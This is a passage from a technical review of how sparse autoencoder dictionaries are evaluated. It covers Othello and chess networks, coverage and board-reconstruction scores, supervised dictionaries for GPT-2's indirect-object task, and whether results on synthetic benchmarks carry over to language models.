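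Du and colleagues also looked for latents that detect stable discs, which nobody can flip for the rest of the game. The best candidates were in layers 2 to 4, and two latents in layer 2 scored about 0.95. Both scores were for corners, where a disc is always stable, so a latent that detects an occupied corner would score just as well. Their rule for stability also counts any edge disc next to a stable one as stable, whatever its colour, although a white disc beside a black corner can still be flipped. The results varied between seeds, and Du and colleagues accept that the latents may represent simpler edge and corner patterns instead of stability.

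Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used SAEs to detect illegal moves. They replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one, such as a move to an occupied square, and measured how far the activation shifted from each turn to the next. The detector needs no examples of illegal moves, because it flags shifts that are unusually small compared with those at the same stage of legal games.

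This detector had an AUROC of 0.68 on the activations after the sixth of the network's eight layers. Several of the eight SAE types scored higher when Cao and colleagues measured the steps between latent activations instead. The Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, scored highest at about 0.75. A linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94, so even the best SAE detector left most of the linearly readable information about legality unused. The detector adds up changes across all 8,192 latents, so its improvement does not show that any one of them represents a rule.

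The same SAEs give more favourable results for how much of the board a dictionary can represent. Cao and colleagues chose them to have similar sparsity, with L0 between 184 and 260, but their F1 scores on board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The highest score shows that latents from a fairly late layer can together recover most of a position. It can't be compared directly with Aizi's 9 or 33, because these SAEs have eight times as many latents and the score counts squares that several latents describe jointly. Since scores varied so much at similar sparsity, a poor result from one SAE is weak evidence of what another could find in the same activations.

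## Chess and Othello models scored by coverage and board reconstruction

Aizi counted a property of the board as found only if a single latent detected it well, so a dictionary got no credit for a property that several latents detected together. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, introduced one score for single latents and another for the whole dictionary. They applied both to more than 500 SAEs for Othello and more than 500 for chess.

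### The chess model and its properties

The Othello network is the original Othello-GPT. The chess network has the same architecture but was trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, a public chess server. It reads games one character at a time as text, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and is never given the board position. Its predicted moves are legal 99.8% of the time.

A board-state property is a yes-or-no fact that code can compute from the position. Chess has six kinds of piece in two colours and 64 squares, which gives 768 facts such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello has 128, one for each side's disc on each square. For chess, the team added 14 strategic concepts, including forks, castling rights and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing its king. Two concepts, the squares the opponent threatens and the squares the player can legally move to, have one property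 per square, so there are 140 strategy properties. The team defined none for Othello because Othello-GPT learned from random moves.

They trained the SAEs on activations after the sixth layer and scored them only at the token just before White's move, which in the chess text is the full stop after the move number. The correct board position is unclear partway through a move, such as after the "N" in "Nf3".

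The chess scores also leave out pieces that are still on their starting squares. An SAE trained on the first layer, where linear probes find very little about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction when these pieces counted and 0.01 when they did not. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so the move number is enough to guess much of the board.

### How the two scores work

Both scores use each latent as a yes-or-no detector, which counts as on if the latent's activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its highest value on the dataset. The team tried every $t$ from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

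The threshold can change what a latent appears to mean. Whenever one chess latent exceeded 20% of its maximum activation, there was a white knight on f3. At a threshold of zero, this was true 98% of the time. The latent also coincided with a black bishop on g4 79% of the time at a threshold of zero, and 98% of the time at a threshold of 50%.

Coverage finds the latent with the highest F1 for each property and averages these F1 scores. If $G$ is the set of properties and $\phi_{i,t}$ is latent $i$ with threshold $t$, then

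$$\text{Coverage} = \max_t\;\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\;\max_i\; F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g)$$

This version uses one threshold for all properties, as the team's description implies. Their printed formula puts the search over $t$ inside the sum, which would allow a different threshold for each property.

Board reconstruction takes four steps:

1. On 1,000 training games, find every property that holds on at least 95% of the positions where a given latent is on. One latent can predict several properties, and one property can have many latents.
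2. On 1,000 other games, predict a property whenever at least one of its latents is on.
3. Compare the predicted board with the real one, compute the F1 for each position and average over positions. Correctly leaving a square empty earns no credit.
4. Repeat for each threshold and keep the best result.

### Why the scores can disagree

Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each might represent the knight with a different arrangement of pawns. Every latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 is 0.4. Reconstruction uses all four latents together, so the knight is recovered every time. In general, if $n$ such latents divide a property equally, its coverage is $2/(n+1)$, but its reconstruction is still perfect.

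Conversely, a property can score high on coverage but be missing from the reconstruction, because reconstruction uses only latents with at least 95% precision. A latent with a precision and recall of 0.9 for a property contributes 0.9 to coverage, but unless another latent detects that property precisely enough, reconstruction never predicts it.

Redundant latents can also lower the reconstruction score. Suppose ten latents all fire on the same 100 positions with the knight, and each also fires on five positions without it that none of the others fire on. Every latent passes with a precision of 95.2%, but together they produce 50 false alarms, which lowers their combined precision to 67%.

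A high reconstruction score doesn't require latents for individual pieces, because human chess games repeat the same openings and a latent that recognises one opening position predicts every piece in it.

### The best scores

| Score | SAE, random network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
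| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

SAEs trained on the random networks, which have the same architecture as the trained ones but random weights, score far lower, so most of the reconstruction score depends on what the trained networks learned. Linear probes recover nearly all the board information. The SAEs' latents together recover most of it, especially in Othello, but usually no single latent closely matches a property. The chess coverage of 0.48 is about what perfectly precise latents would get if each property had three of them, each firing on a different third of the positions where the property holds.

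An appendix to the paper lists lower scores for the best SAE on the same chess properties, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. There is no explanation for the difference, so the chess figures are less certain than they appear in the table.

Cao and colleagues, who reused the code that scores Othello coverage, explain that it ignores the 64 "empty" properties but still divides by all 192. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the original scores come from the same calculation, the average F1 over the 128 scored properties is 0.78 for the trained network and 0.41 for the random one. The probe's 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it must come from a different calculation.

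This correction also helps explain why the random network doesn't score near zero. Averaged over a full game, about 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc, so each of the 128 properties is true about 27% of the time. A latent that fires on every position has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.27, which gives an F1 of 0.42. The random network's corrected score of 0.41 is about what a latent with no information would get.

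This floor is much lower in chess. At most 32 pieces are on the board, so the 768 properties are true at most 4% of the time on average, and a latent that always fires would score no more than 0.08.

The random Othello network's reconstruction score of 0.08 probably comes instead from the latest token, whose identity even an untrained network passes on. That token reveals one disc, which belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. A dictionary that recovered only this disc would have an average F1 of 0.08 over a full game.

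### Pins, checks and other strategy properties

The strategy scores vary much more, and comparing them with the random network changes how several of them look.

| Property | Coverage, random | Coverage, trained | Reconstruction, random | Reconstruction, trained | Probe, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
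| Player has a queen | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Player can give check | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Fork | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Pin | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

En passant is the most convincing success. This pawn capture is legal only on the turn after an enemy pawn advances two squares and lands beside one of the player's own. The network has to combine the last move with the position of another pawn, and a single latent detects that the capture is available almost as well as the probe does.

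The perfect score for check is less impressive because chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign. The network can copy this from the text without representing where any piece is. Detecting the player's queen is also easy, since most players keep theirs for much of the game and the move number predicts well whether it is gone.

Karvonen and colleagues use "player can give check" to illustrate how coverage can exceed reconstruction, because the best latent has an F1 of 0.54 but may fall short of 95% precision. But an SAE on the random network reaches 0.52, and a latent that always fires would score about the same if the player can give check in about 35% of positions. The coverage score is therefore very weak evidence that the SAE has a latent for this concept. The probe scores 0.93, which shows that the information was in the model's activations, so this is one of the SAE's clearest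 failures in the table.

The SAEs only partly explain the low scores on pins and forks, since the probes also score below 0.7. The researchers suggest that the network does not represent such properties linearly, and say further experiments are needed to determine whether it represents them at all. They found a latent that fires on moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin, whichever piece is pinned. Such a latent can be very precise but still miss most pins, because it detects only one kind.

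### Training with p-annealing

The team also used the scores to test a new way of training SAEs. Counting the active latents would avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, but a count has no useful gradient. p-annealing moves gradually from the L1 penalty towards the count by using the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_i z_i^{\,p}$$

and lowering $p$ during training. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary L1 penalty, and as $p$ approaches 0 each active latent adds almost the same amount, whatever its strength. Doubling an activation doubles its penalty at $p = 1$ but raises it by only 15% at $p = 0.2$, where the team stopped.

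Training was more likely to get stuck in a poor solution when $p$ started low, so they kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowered it steadily. Each change in $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, so they adjusted $\lambda$ to keep the total penalty the same on recent batches.

The SAEs trained this way consistently beat ordinary L1 SAEs on coverage and on the older measures, and their coverage was comparable to Gated SAEs'. Gated SAEs' reconstructions of the chess activations preserved the network's predictions better, but Gated SAEs need 50% more computation each time they run. The team also combined the two methods.

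Lowering $p$ strengthens the penalty's incentive to learn combinations. In the earlier "red triangle" example, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2 at any $p$, while the combined latent's penalty falls from 1.41 at $p = 1$ to 1.07 at $p = 0.2$. The better coverage may instead come from less shrinkage.

### Agreement with older measures

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting L0 against loss recovered. To measure loss recovered, they replace the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the network predicts the next token. The score is 1 if the predictions are as good as before and 0 if they are as bad as when the activations are set to zero. As L0 rises, loss recovered typically climbs steeply and then levels off. Coverage and board reconstruction were both best around the elbow of this curve, where the team had also found the latents easiest to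 interpret by hand.

This supports using the older measures to choose a sparsity setting for a board-game model. The method may be harder to apply to language models, where Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth curve with no clear bend.

SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered, but those with 8,192 scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction. The team had expected wider SAEs to be better and concluded that the new scores capture an improvement that the older measures don't.

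Part of that improvement may come from how the scores are calculated. Adding latents to a dictionary, even useless ones, can never lower coverage or MMCS. It also helps the reconstruction score, because more latents might pass the 95% rule. Comparing both widths on the random networks would show how much of the improvement comes from dictionary size alone.

### Limits of the scores

The team acknowledges that the properties reflect its own knowledge of the games. If the network really represents "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" as one feature, a perfect dictionary would have a latent for that combination and score lower on coverage for both squares. A perfect coverage score may therefore be the wrong target.

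The scores use only positions before White's move, so they also can't distinguish a latent for "my knight on f3" from one for "White's knight on f3", although the two behave differently on Black's turn. The networks mostly represent pieces as "mine" and "the opponent's". For example, one chess latent fires for a knight on e2 when Black is to move and on e7 when White is. The team thinks it may represent an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank, but the scores would credit it only with e7.

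The main results also come from a single layer of each network. In later tests on the other layers, SAE scores followed broadly the same trend with depth as linear probes, although one layer's SAE failed because fewer than 100 of its latents were still alive. The scores do not measure whether the latents are useful for other tasks, such as tracing how the network chooses a move.

### Newer SAEs and the gap to linear probes

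Later SAE designs have not clearly closed the gap. On the chess network, Bussmann and colleagues found no significant difference between Matryoshka SAEs and the L1, p-annealed, Gated and TopK types on either score. All of them did best with an L0 of 150 or less, and the Matryoshka SAEs fell somewhat behind at higher values. They suggest that this is because 150 active latents is already many for a 512-dimensional activation. The test may also suit Matryoshka SAEs poorly, because they are designed to keep general latents intact and most piece-square facts have no parent-child relation to each other.

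Cao and colleagues tested newer SAE types, including BatchTopK and SpaDE, on the same Othello layer. Coverage reached about 0.5 across hundreds of trained SAEs, close to the original 0.52. Among their eight SAEs of similar sparsity, the best reconstruction score was 0.938, below both the original 0.95 and the probe's 0.99. They chose those eight for sparsity, so a different setting might reconstruct the board better, but nothing in the results suggests a large improvement.

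Changing the network itself has had a larger effect. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained chess networks and, without using an SAE, scored the MLP neurons as if they were latents. An ordinary network had a coverage of 0.356 and a reconstruction score of 0.608. Their design, MoE-X, divides each MLP block into eight smaller networks, called experts, and uses two for each token, favouring those with the fewest active neurons. Its coverage was 0.428 and its reconstruction score was 0.840, nearly equal to the best SAE's 0.85.

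Dividing the blocks into experts improved reconstruction more than making the neurons sparse did. A standard network of experts already scored 0.734 on reconstruction. When Yang and colleagues switched its experts to ReLU neurons without changing how the network chose between experts, the average number of active neurons fell from about 4,091 to 166. Reconstruction rose to 0.829, but coverage fell slightly, from 0.424 to 0.418. The sparse neurons were evidently more precise but did not match whole properties any better.

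A wider layer did improve coverage. Coverage reached 0.53 in a network whose MLP blocks had 16 neurons per activation dimension. An SAE with 4,096 latents on a smaller network scored 0.45, with a similar total number of parameters. The comparison uses only one SAE size. Both scores are far below the probe's 0.98.

### Dictionaries for stronger chess networks

Several groups have trained dictionaries on networks that play chess well or imitate human players. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) used L0 and explained variance to choose its SAE's settings, but neither metric measures whether the latents match chess concepts.

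*Playing Dumb* (2026) used labelled chess concepts to choose SAEs for Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at different skill levels. The study trained SAEs on the output of each of Maia-2's two MLP blocks and, following Karvonen and colleagues, compared settings by how well the best single latent detected each of 93 concepts. The selected SAEs had 16,384 latents and closely preserved the network's moves and its estimates of who would win.

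That study measured detection by AUROC, which is more lenient than F1 for rare concepts. Suppose a fork occurs in 1% of positions, and a latent fires on 90% of those and 5% of the others. Its AUROC is about 0.93, but only 15% of the positions it fires on contain a fork, so its F1 is 0.26.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela Chess Zero, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained TopK transcoders on its MLP blocks and a similar sparse replacement for its attention blocks. They then wrote a rule for each of 21 selected latents and measured how often the two agreed. The table gives five examples.

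| What the latent detects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares a bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's threat to checkmate with the queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Check that wins a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The perfect score for knights comes from the first layer of a network that receives the board as input, so it reveals little about what the network has worked out. The tactical latents are more informative but match their rules much less closely. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to concepts being split across several latents, and argue that consistently high precision supports their interpretations, particularly for rare tactics. But five of their six complex tactical latents have precision between 64.5% and 83.5%, which would fail the 95% rule used for board reconstruction.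 The descriptions may be too broad, or the latents may respond to something else that often accompanies these tactics.

Three chess players still rated the transcoder latents as more consistent than individual MLP neurons, with average scores of 4.15 and 2.05 out of 5. Latents can have both high ratings and low rule scores because a player looking at a latent's strongest activations can recognise a theme without seeing how many other examples of it the latent misses.

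*Chessformer* (2026) makes that kind of inspection easier with Maia-3, a network that processes each square as a separate token. The network's cross-layer transcoder has latents for forks and pins that activate most strongly on the squares involved. Researchers could therefore write a rule to test whether a pin latent activates on the pinned piece's square, which is stricter than checking whether the board contains a pin.

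## Dictionary latents that match no known feature

Researchers can test whether a latent detects pins in chess because someone wrote a rule for pins, but most latents in a board-game dictionary have no such rule. In Aizi's Othello SAE, the great majority of the 1,024 latents did not classify the contents of any square. He could interpret only a few of them, because each one required him to guess a pattern and write code to check it.

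An unmatched latent may be an artefact of the SAE's training. It may also represent a combination of listed properties, like Aizi's latent for white discs on all five squares from F2 to F6, or something real that nobody listed. For example, He and colleagues found a latent that fires when a player has just moved to one particular square and flipped the disc above it, which describes a move rather than the contents of a single square. Real features can also be uninteresting, and Karvonen and colleagues report that many of their latents detect only surface properties of the text, such as the presence of certain tokens.

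### How the scores treat an unmatched latent

Suppose property A holds in 10% of positions, and property B also holds in 30% of those. Property C holds in 10% of all positions, but never in the same position as A. The table shows how well three latents would detect A.

| The latent fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| A or C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
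| Something unrelated, in 10% of positions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The latent for "A and B" fires only when A is present, but its AUROC for A is far below Aizi's threshold of 0.9, and its coverage score for A is only 0.46. Board reconstruction can still use it because its precision is above 95%. The latent for "A or C" passes Aizi's threshold for both A and C, so his count would match it to two features, but board reconstruction discards it.

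A latent that matches none of the researchers' listed features gets the same scores whether it represents a real feature or nothing at all. Coverage, MMCS and MCC keep only the best match for each listed feature, so the remaining latents don't affect the score directly. In a small dictionary they can lower it indirectly, because each latent used for an unlisted feature leaves one fewer for the listed ones. An SAE that found more of what the network represents could therefore score worse than one that found fewer features overall but more of the listed ones.

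### The dispute over Othello

Bloom's main objection to Aizi's count was that a researcher can't choose the network's features. A probe can read many properties from an activation, but unless we know how Othello-GPT works out the legal moves, we have little reason to expect a latent for each property. He also objected that the sparsity penalty favours combinations of features.

A later result supports his point about probes. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal move: onto an occupied square, onto an empty square without trapping any discs, and out of turn. Othello-GPT was trained only on legal games, so it never had to represent these violations, but the probes could still tell them apart. The probes presumably rely on by-products of other computations, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the dictionary will contain a matching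 latent.

A simple calculation also supports the argument about combinations. Suppose that each of the 60 squares outside the centre adds one of three directions (mine, yours or empty) at strength 1, and that all the directions are at right angles to each other. A dictionary with one latent per direction needs 180 latents, of which 60 are active, for an L1 penalty of 60. A dictionary could instead take the squares in groups of three and have a latent for each of the 27 ways to fill a group. It would need 540 latents, of which 20 are active, and its penalty would be $20\sqrt{3}$, or about 35, so the L1 penalty pushes towards combinations. Aizi's SAE had enough latents for this second dictionary, but about 122 were active at a time, so it evidently learned neither.

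However, Bloom's two arguments imply opposite conclusions about the SAE. If the network represents combinations of squares, an SAE that finds them is correct, and the list of single squares is the wrong set of features to test it against. If the network represents single squares and the sparsity penalty makes the SAE learn combinations instead, the SAE is wrong, and its latents partly reflect the loss function.

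The evidence favours single squares over combinations of squares, at least in the middle layers. Editing a square's probe directions changes the predicted moves as expected. When Singh and colleagues removed those directions, a new probe couldn't recover any information about the square. This isn't conclusive, because a direction for "mine" could also be an average over many combinations that include that square.

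Aizi replied that a network might contain both a description people can read and an alien one, and that an SAE might produce many interpretable latents but still miss the readable description. That would matter to anyone using SAEs to inspect a dangerous system. He offered Othello as one example of how this could happen and did not present it as a reason to give up on SAEs.

Taken literally, his standard is too strict. The 60 squares give 180 facts about single squares, 15,930 about pairs and over 900,000 about triples. A person could understand any of these facts, but no dictionary could have a latent for each. It is more reasonable to expect latents for the single squares than for most other sets of facts, because that list is compact and the network uses it to choose moves. An SAE that misses a description meeting both conditions has a real limitation, whatever else it finds.

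The seriousness of this limitation depends on whether someone can combine the latents to recover the known features. The best Othello SAE scored 0.95 on board reconstruction, so its latents together contain almost the whole position. But the reconstruction procedure uses labelled boards to decide which latents to combine. Someone who didn't know what an Othello board was would have no obvious way to discover the squares from the same latents.

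### Telling the cases apart

One approach is to extend the list of known features with combinations that code can compute. Singh and colleagues did something similar for Othello-GPT's MLP neurons, fitting a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from facts about the board. Each tree gives a logical formula such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". The same method could be applied to latents. Formulas need to be tested on new games because, with almost a million triples to choose from, some will fit the original games by luck. If a formula predicts a latent on new games, the latent tracks a combination of listed facts, but that combination may exist only in the SAE.

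Bloom proposed training a probe on a few latents at a time. As with planted circles, the probe must be limited to a few. If the dictionary describes squares in groups of two, the probe needs three latents to tell whether a square is "mine", one for each possible state of the other square. With groups of three, it needs nine. The number of latents needed is a rough measure of how thoroughly the latents mix a property with others. Even a successful probe doesn't show whether the network or the SAE did the mixing, and it gives no information about latents unrelated to the list of known features.

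Training an SAE on a network with random weights helps identify latents that don't depend on anything the network learned. Similar latents that appear there probably reflect the input tokens or the SAE's own training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also calls for a control, such as leaving out chess pieces on their starting squares, when surface form can predict a property. It found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks it reviewed. A latent that appears only with trained weights can still be an artefact, because the sparsity penalty can merge learned features.

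Deleting a latent tests whether its direction matters to the network. Aizi's F2-to-F6 latent can be tested on boards where F1 is empty and F7 is black. The five white discs between them make F1 a legal move for Black, so deleting the latent should make the network less likely to predict F1. That result would show that the network uses information in the latent's direction, but not that it has a feature for the whole line. If the direction is just the sum of the five squares' directions, deleting it disturbs all five, which would also change the prediction. Subtracting the single-square directions from the latent's direction would help to distinguish the two cases. A large remainder that also affects the predicted moves would suggest a separate feature.

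Latents that recur across random seeds are unlikely to be accidents of one run, but they may still be distortions that lower the loss, like the "red triangle" latent.

### Supervised dictionaries for a language task

For some narrow tasks, researchers know enough about a language model to build a dictionary by hand and compare an SAE with it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work traced this ability to 26 attention heads, which detect the repeated name and copy the other one.

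The team described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (IO, here Mary), the subject (S, here John) and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then approximated each activation in these heads as

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over all prompts. The vector for "IO is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that indirect object, minus $\bar{a}$. The other vectors work the same way, so every activation uses exactly three.

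The researchers picked these attributes themselves, but they tested the choice. When they subtracted one vector and added another to change Mary to Mike, the network usually made the prediction it would have made for the changed prompt. Describing prompts by their first, second and third names, which seems just as natural, approximated the network's behaviour poorly.

They also tried separate vectors for combinations such as "Mary, first" and "Mary, second". The reconstructions were nearly the same. Although each combination could have had its own direction, the vectors behaved to a considerable extent like a name vector plus a shared position vector. The name and the order therefore look like separate features here. The Othello dispute lacks this kind of evidence.

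An SAE might represent the same information without having a latent for "Mary". Makelov and colleagues therefore changed one attribute of a prompt and searched for latents to remove from and add to the original prompt's activation that would bring it as close as possible to the changed prompt's activation. An edit succeeds if the network then predicts the same token as it does with the changed prompt's real activation. Changing two latents allows about as much freedom as a supervised edit, which swaps one vector for another.

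They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because combination latents could otherwise pass too easily. An SAE with about 100,000 latents, one for every combination of two names and an order, could change any attribute by swapping one latent, but the swap would replace the whole reconstruction.

Ordinary L1 SAEs were much worse at these edits than the supervised dictionary, but Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with it. The TopK SAEs used three active latents, the same number as in the supervised dictionary. In a control, SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values did much worse, so the search cannot succeed with just any dictionary.

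Edits worked less well when the team chose latents by their F1 score for the attribute than when it searched freely. Some of this gap is expected, because the free search optimises each edit separately. But the gap also suggests that some latents carried an attribute without matching it closely, so a list of good matches would omit them.

Direction scores can mislead in a similar way. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), a post written between two versions of the paper, reports that Gated SAEs made better edits than L1 SAEs, although their latents had somewhat lower cosine similarities with the supervised vectors. The post suggests that the supervised vectors may miss some interesting structure.

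All these SAEs were trained on prompts from the task itself. L1 SAEs trained on ordinary web text did far worse. In the first version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) report that 32 or more latents in the web-text SAEs often had to be changed to have a noticeable effect, and that these SAEs did only about as well as the frozen SAEs trained on the task.

### A missing attribute and a split one

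In one attention head, the queries (the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the head attends to) contain both names. The network uses both, since removing either changes its preference for the correct name by a similar amount. Makelov and colleagues trained L1 SAEs with 1,024 to 8,192 latents on these queries and counted the names for which some latent had an F1 of at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient because it guarantees only that precision and recall are both at least a third.

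| L1 penalty | Indirect-object names found | Subject names found |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81–85% | 5–10% |
| 0.2 | 38–63% | 1–6% |
| 0.04 | 4–54% | 0% |

They call this feature occlusion and suspect it happens because the indirect-object vectors are slightly longer. When they subtracted part of those vectors from the activations, the SAEs found more subject names. Random vectors with similar lengths produced a similar effect in a toy model.

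This is the kind of failure Aizi had in mind. The network uses the subject's name, and a simple dictionary describes it well, but the SAEs mostly leave it out. The first version of the paper found that edits to the subject also failed in the queries of this type of head, even when they changed up to six latents, which is evidence against the names being spread over several latents instead.

The SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names. This attribute has two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same order. These sets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. If ten latents divided one of the orders equally, each would have an F1 of only 0.18.

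Makelov and colleagues checked whether this was overfitting by retraining with other seeds and other data. The latents for order were more similar between runs than expected by chance, so they concluded that overfitting was not the only cause. This evidence is weaker if the comparison used the latents' directions, because all the latents for one order probably point partly along that order's direction. Two runs would then look somewhat alike even if they had split the prompts in completely different ways.

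The same splitting occurred in a toy model with two round clusters of points. The ideal SAE would have one latent for each cluster, but a suitably randomised SAE with enough latents had a lower loss. This was true for any L1 penalty, even with unlimited data. The extra latents presumably reconstruct some of the scatter within each cluster, which two latents cannot do. Meaningless latents can therefore lower the SAE's training loss.

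The team accepts that the splitting in GPT-2 may not be a mistake, because the best sparse description of these activations may not include a two-valued order. The supervised dictionary can't rule this out, since it was designed with only one vector for each order.

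## Whether the results carry over to language models

Researchers can build a supervised dictionary, like the one for GPT-2's name task, only for a task they already understand in detail. For most of what a language model does, they have to reason from synthetic data, toy models and games. One argument is that an SAE that can't find the features in ideal data won't find them in a language model. Another is that success on ideal data will carry over to a language model. These arguments need different assumptions, and either could be wrong while the other is right.

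### The argument from failure

Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a direction by construction, yet none of the five SAE architectures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on it recovered the features perfectly. Poor SAE results on language models are often explained by suggesting that the model's features may not be exactly linear, but that can't explain the failures here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis. However, their results don't show that the hypothesis is true of language models, where SAEs may be limited both by their own flaws and by features that aren't exactly linear.

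The argument also fails if planted data is harder than a language model's activations, for example because its active features interfere more. If $k$ features are active at equal strength along random directions in $n$ dimensions, the interference along any other feature's direction is typically about $\sqrt{k/n}$ times that strength.

| Data | Active features | Dimensions | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
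| Korznikov and colleagues | 20 | 100 | 0.45 |
| SynthSAEBench | 34 | 768 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, if 125 features are active | 125 | 2,304 | 0.23 |

A standard SAE on Gemma has an L0 of 125. If that is roughly the true number of active features per token, SynthSAEBench has about as much interference as Gemma, and the data of Korznikov and colleagues has twice as much. Gemma would need about 460 active features per token to have as much interference as the Korznikov data.

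Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, since three of their four architectures failed even with independent features. But BatchTopK, which recovered only three of their 3,200 features, reached an MCC of 0.76 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained it on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated and form a hierarchy. Failure on one synthetic dataset therefore doesn't by itself imply failure on another, or on a language model.

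SynthSAEBench could still be harder than a large language model in some ways. On average, each of its features has a highest cosine similarity of 0.15 with any other feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that this figure would be below 0.1 for ten trillion random features in a model with 6,000 dimensions. Random directions may also cause more interference than the ones a network learns, because toy models tend to put features that fire together at right angles. But networks may also give related concepts similar directions, which makes them harder to separate.

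Rare features are probably less of a problem in planted data than in a language model. SynthSAEBench hardly tests them, but a language model may well have features for people or places that appear once in a million tokens. An SAE that fails on the benchmark's rarest features is unlikely to do better on features like these.

The argument from failure is most convincing when an experiment isolates one cause that is clearly also present in language models. Absorption, for example, appeared with just four perpendicular features, so crowding couldn't have caused it. It required only that one feature imply another, as many concepts in text do.

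### The argument from success

Success on planted data requires more assumptions to carry over. The language model's features have to be mostly single directions, and their frequencies, strengths and correlations have to fall within the range where the method works. Researchers also have to find good settings without knowing the true features. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the correct width and L0, which nobody knows for Gemma.

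Nobody can currently check most of these assumptions directly. If a method works on many kinds of planted data, the language model is more likely to fall within the range it can handle. Success on a single dataset is only weak evidence of this. The Conjecture team's first SAEs recovered nearly all their planted features, but the plots for their language model looked quite different.

Even if the features are recoverable, a score such as MCC may not predict which SAE is most useful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 SAEs on language models and found that the best one depends on the task, so no single ranking on planted data could match the rankings on every task.

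### Five findings that SynthSAEBench reproduces

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support their benchmark by showing that it reproduces five findings from language models:

1. Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench.
3. SAE latents are worse classifiers than linear probes.
4. A higher L0 improves recall and lowers precision.
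5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

All five findings had been reported in 2024 and 2025, before the benchmark came out, so none of them was a prediction. Chanin himself had written the report on Matching Pursuit. Reproducing known findings is still useful, because a benchmark that contradicted them would be suspect. It counts for more if the benchmark could easily have failed to reproduce them.

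The precision and recall results were very likely to carry over to language models, because a detector that fires more often will usually produce more true positives and more false positives, whatever the data. A classifier trained with labels should also beat a latent trained without them on almost any dataset with interference.

BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well, but this depends partly on tuning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's initial threshold and other settings to work well on synthetic data. When Korznikov and colleagues trained both on the same benchmark with $k = 20$, JumpReLU recovered the features clearly better. Matryoshka SAEs came last in that comparison, so the Matryoshka result also depends on settings.

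Matching Pursuit is the most informative of the five, because the benchmark's designers didn't obviously build the result in. Their explanation, that the flexible encoder fits the interference between features, can also be tested. If this happens in language models too, Matching Pursuit's advantage in reconstruction should be larger in narrower models from the same family. The test would be imperfect because narrower models may also represent fewer features, but a successful prediction would be better evidence for the benchmark than reproducing another known finding.

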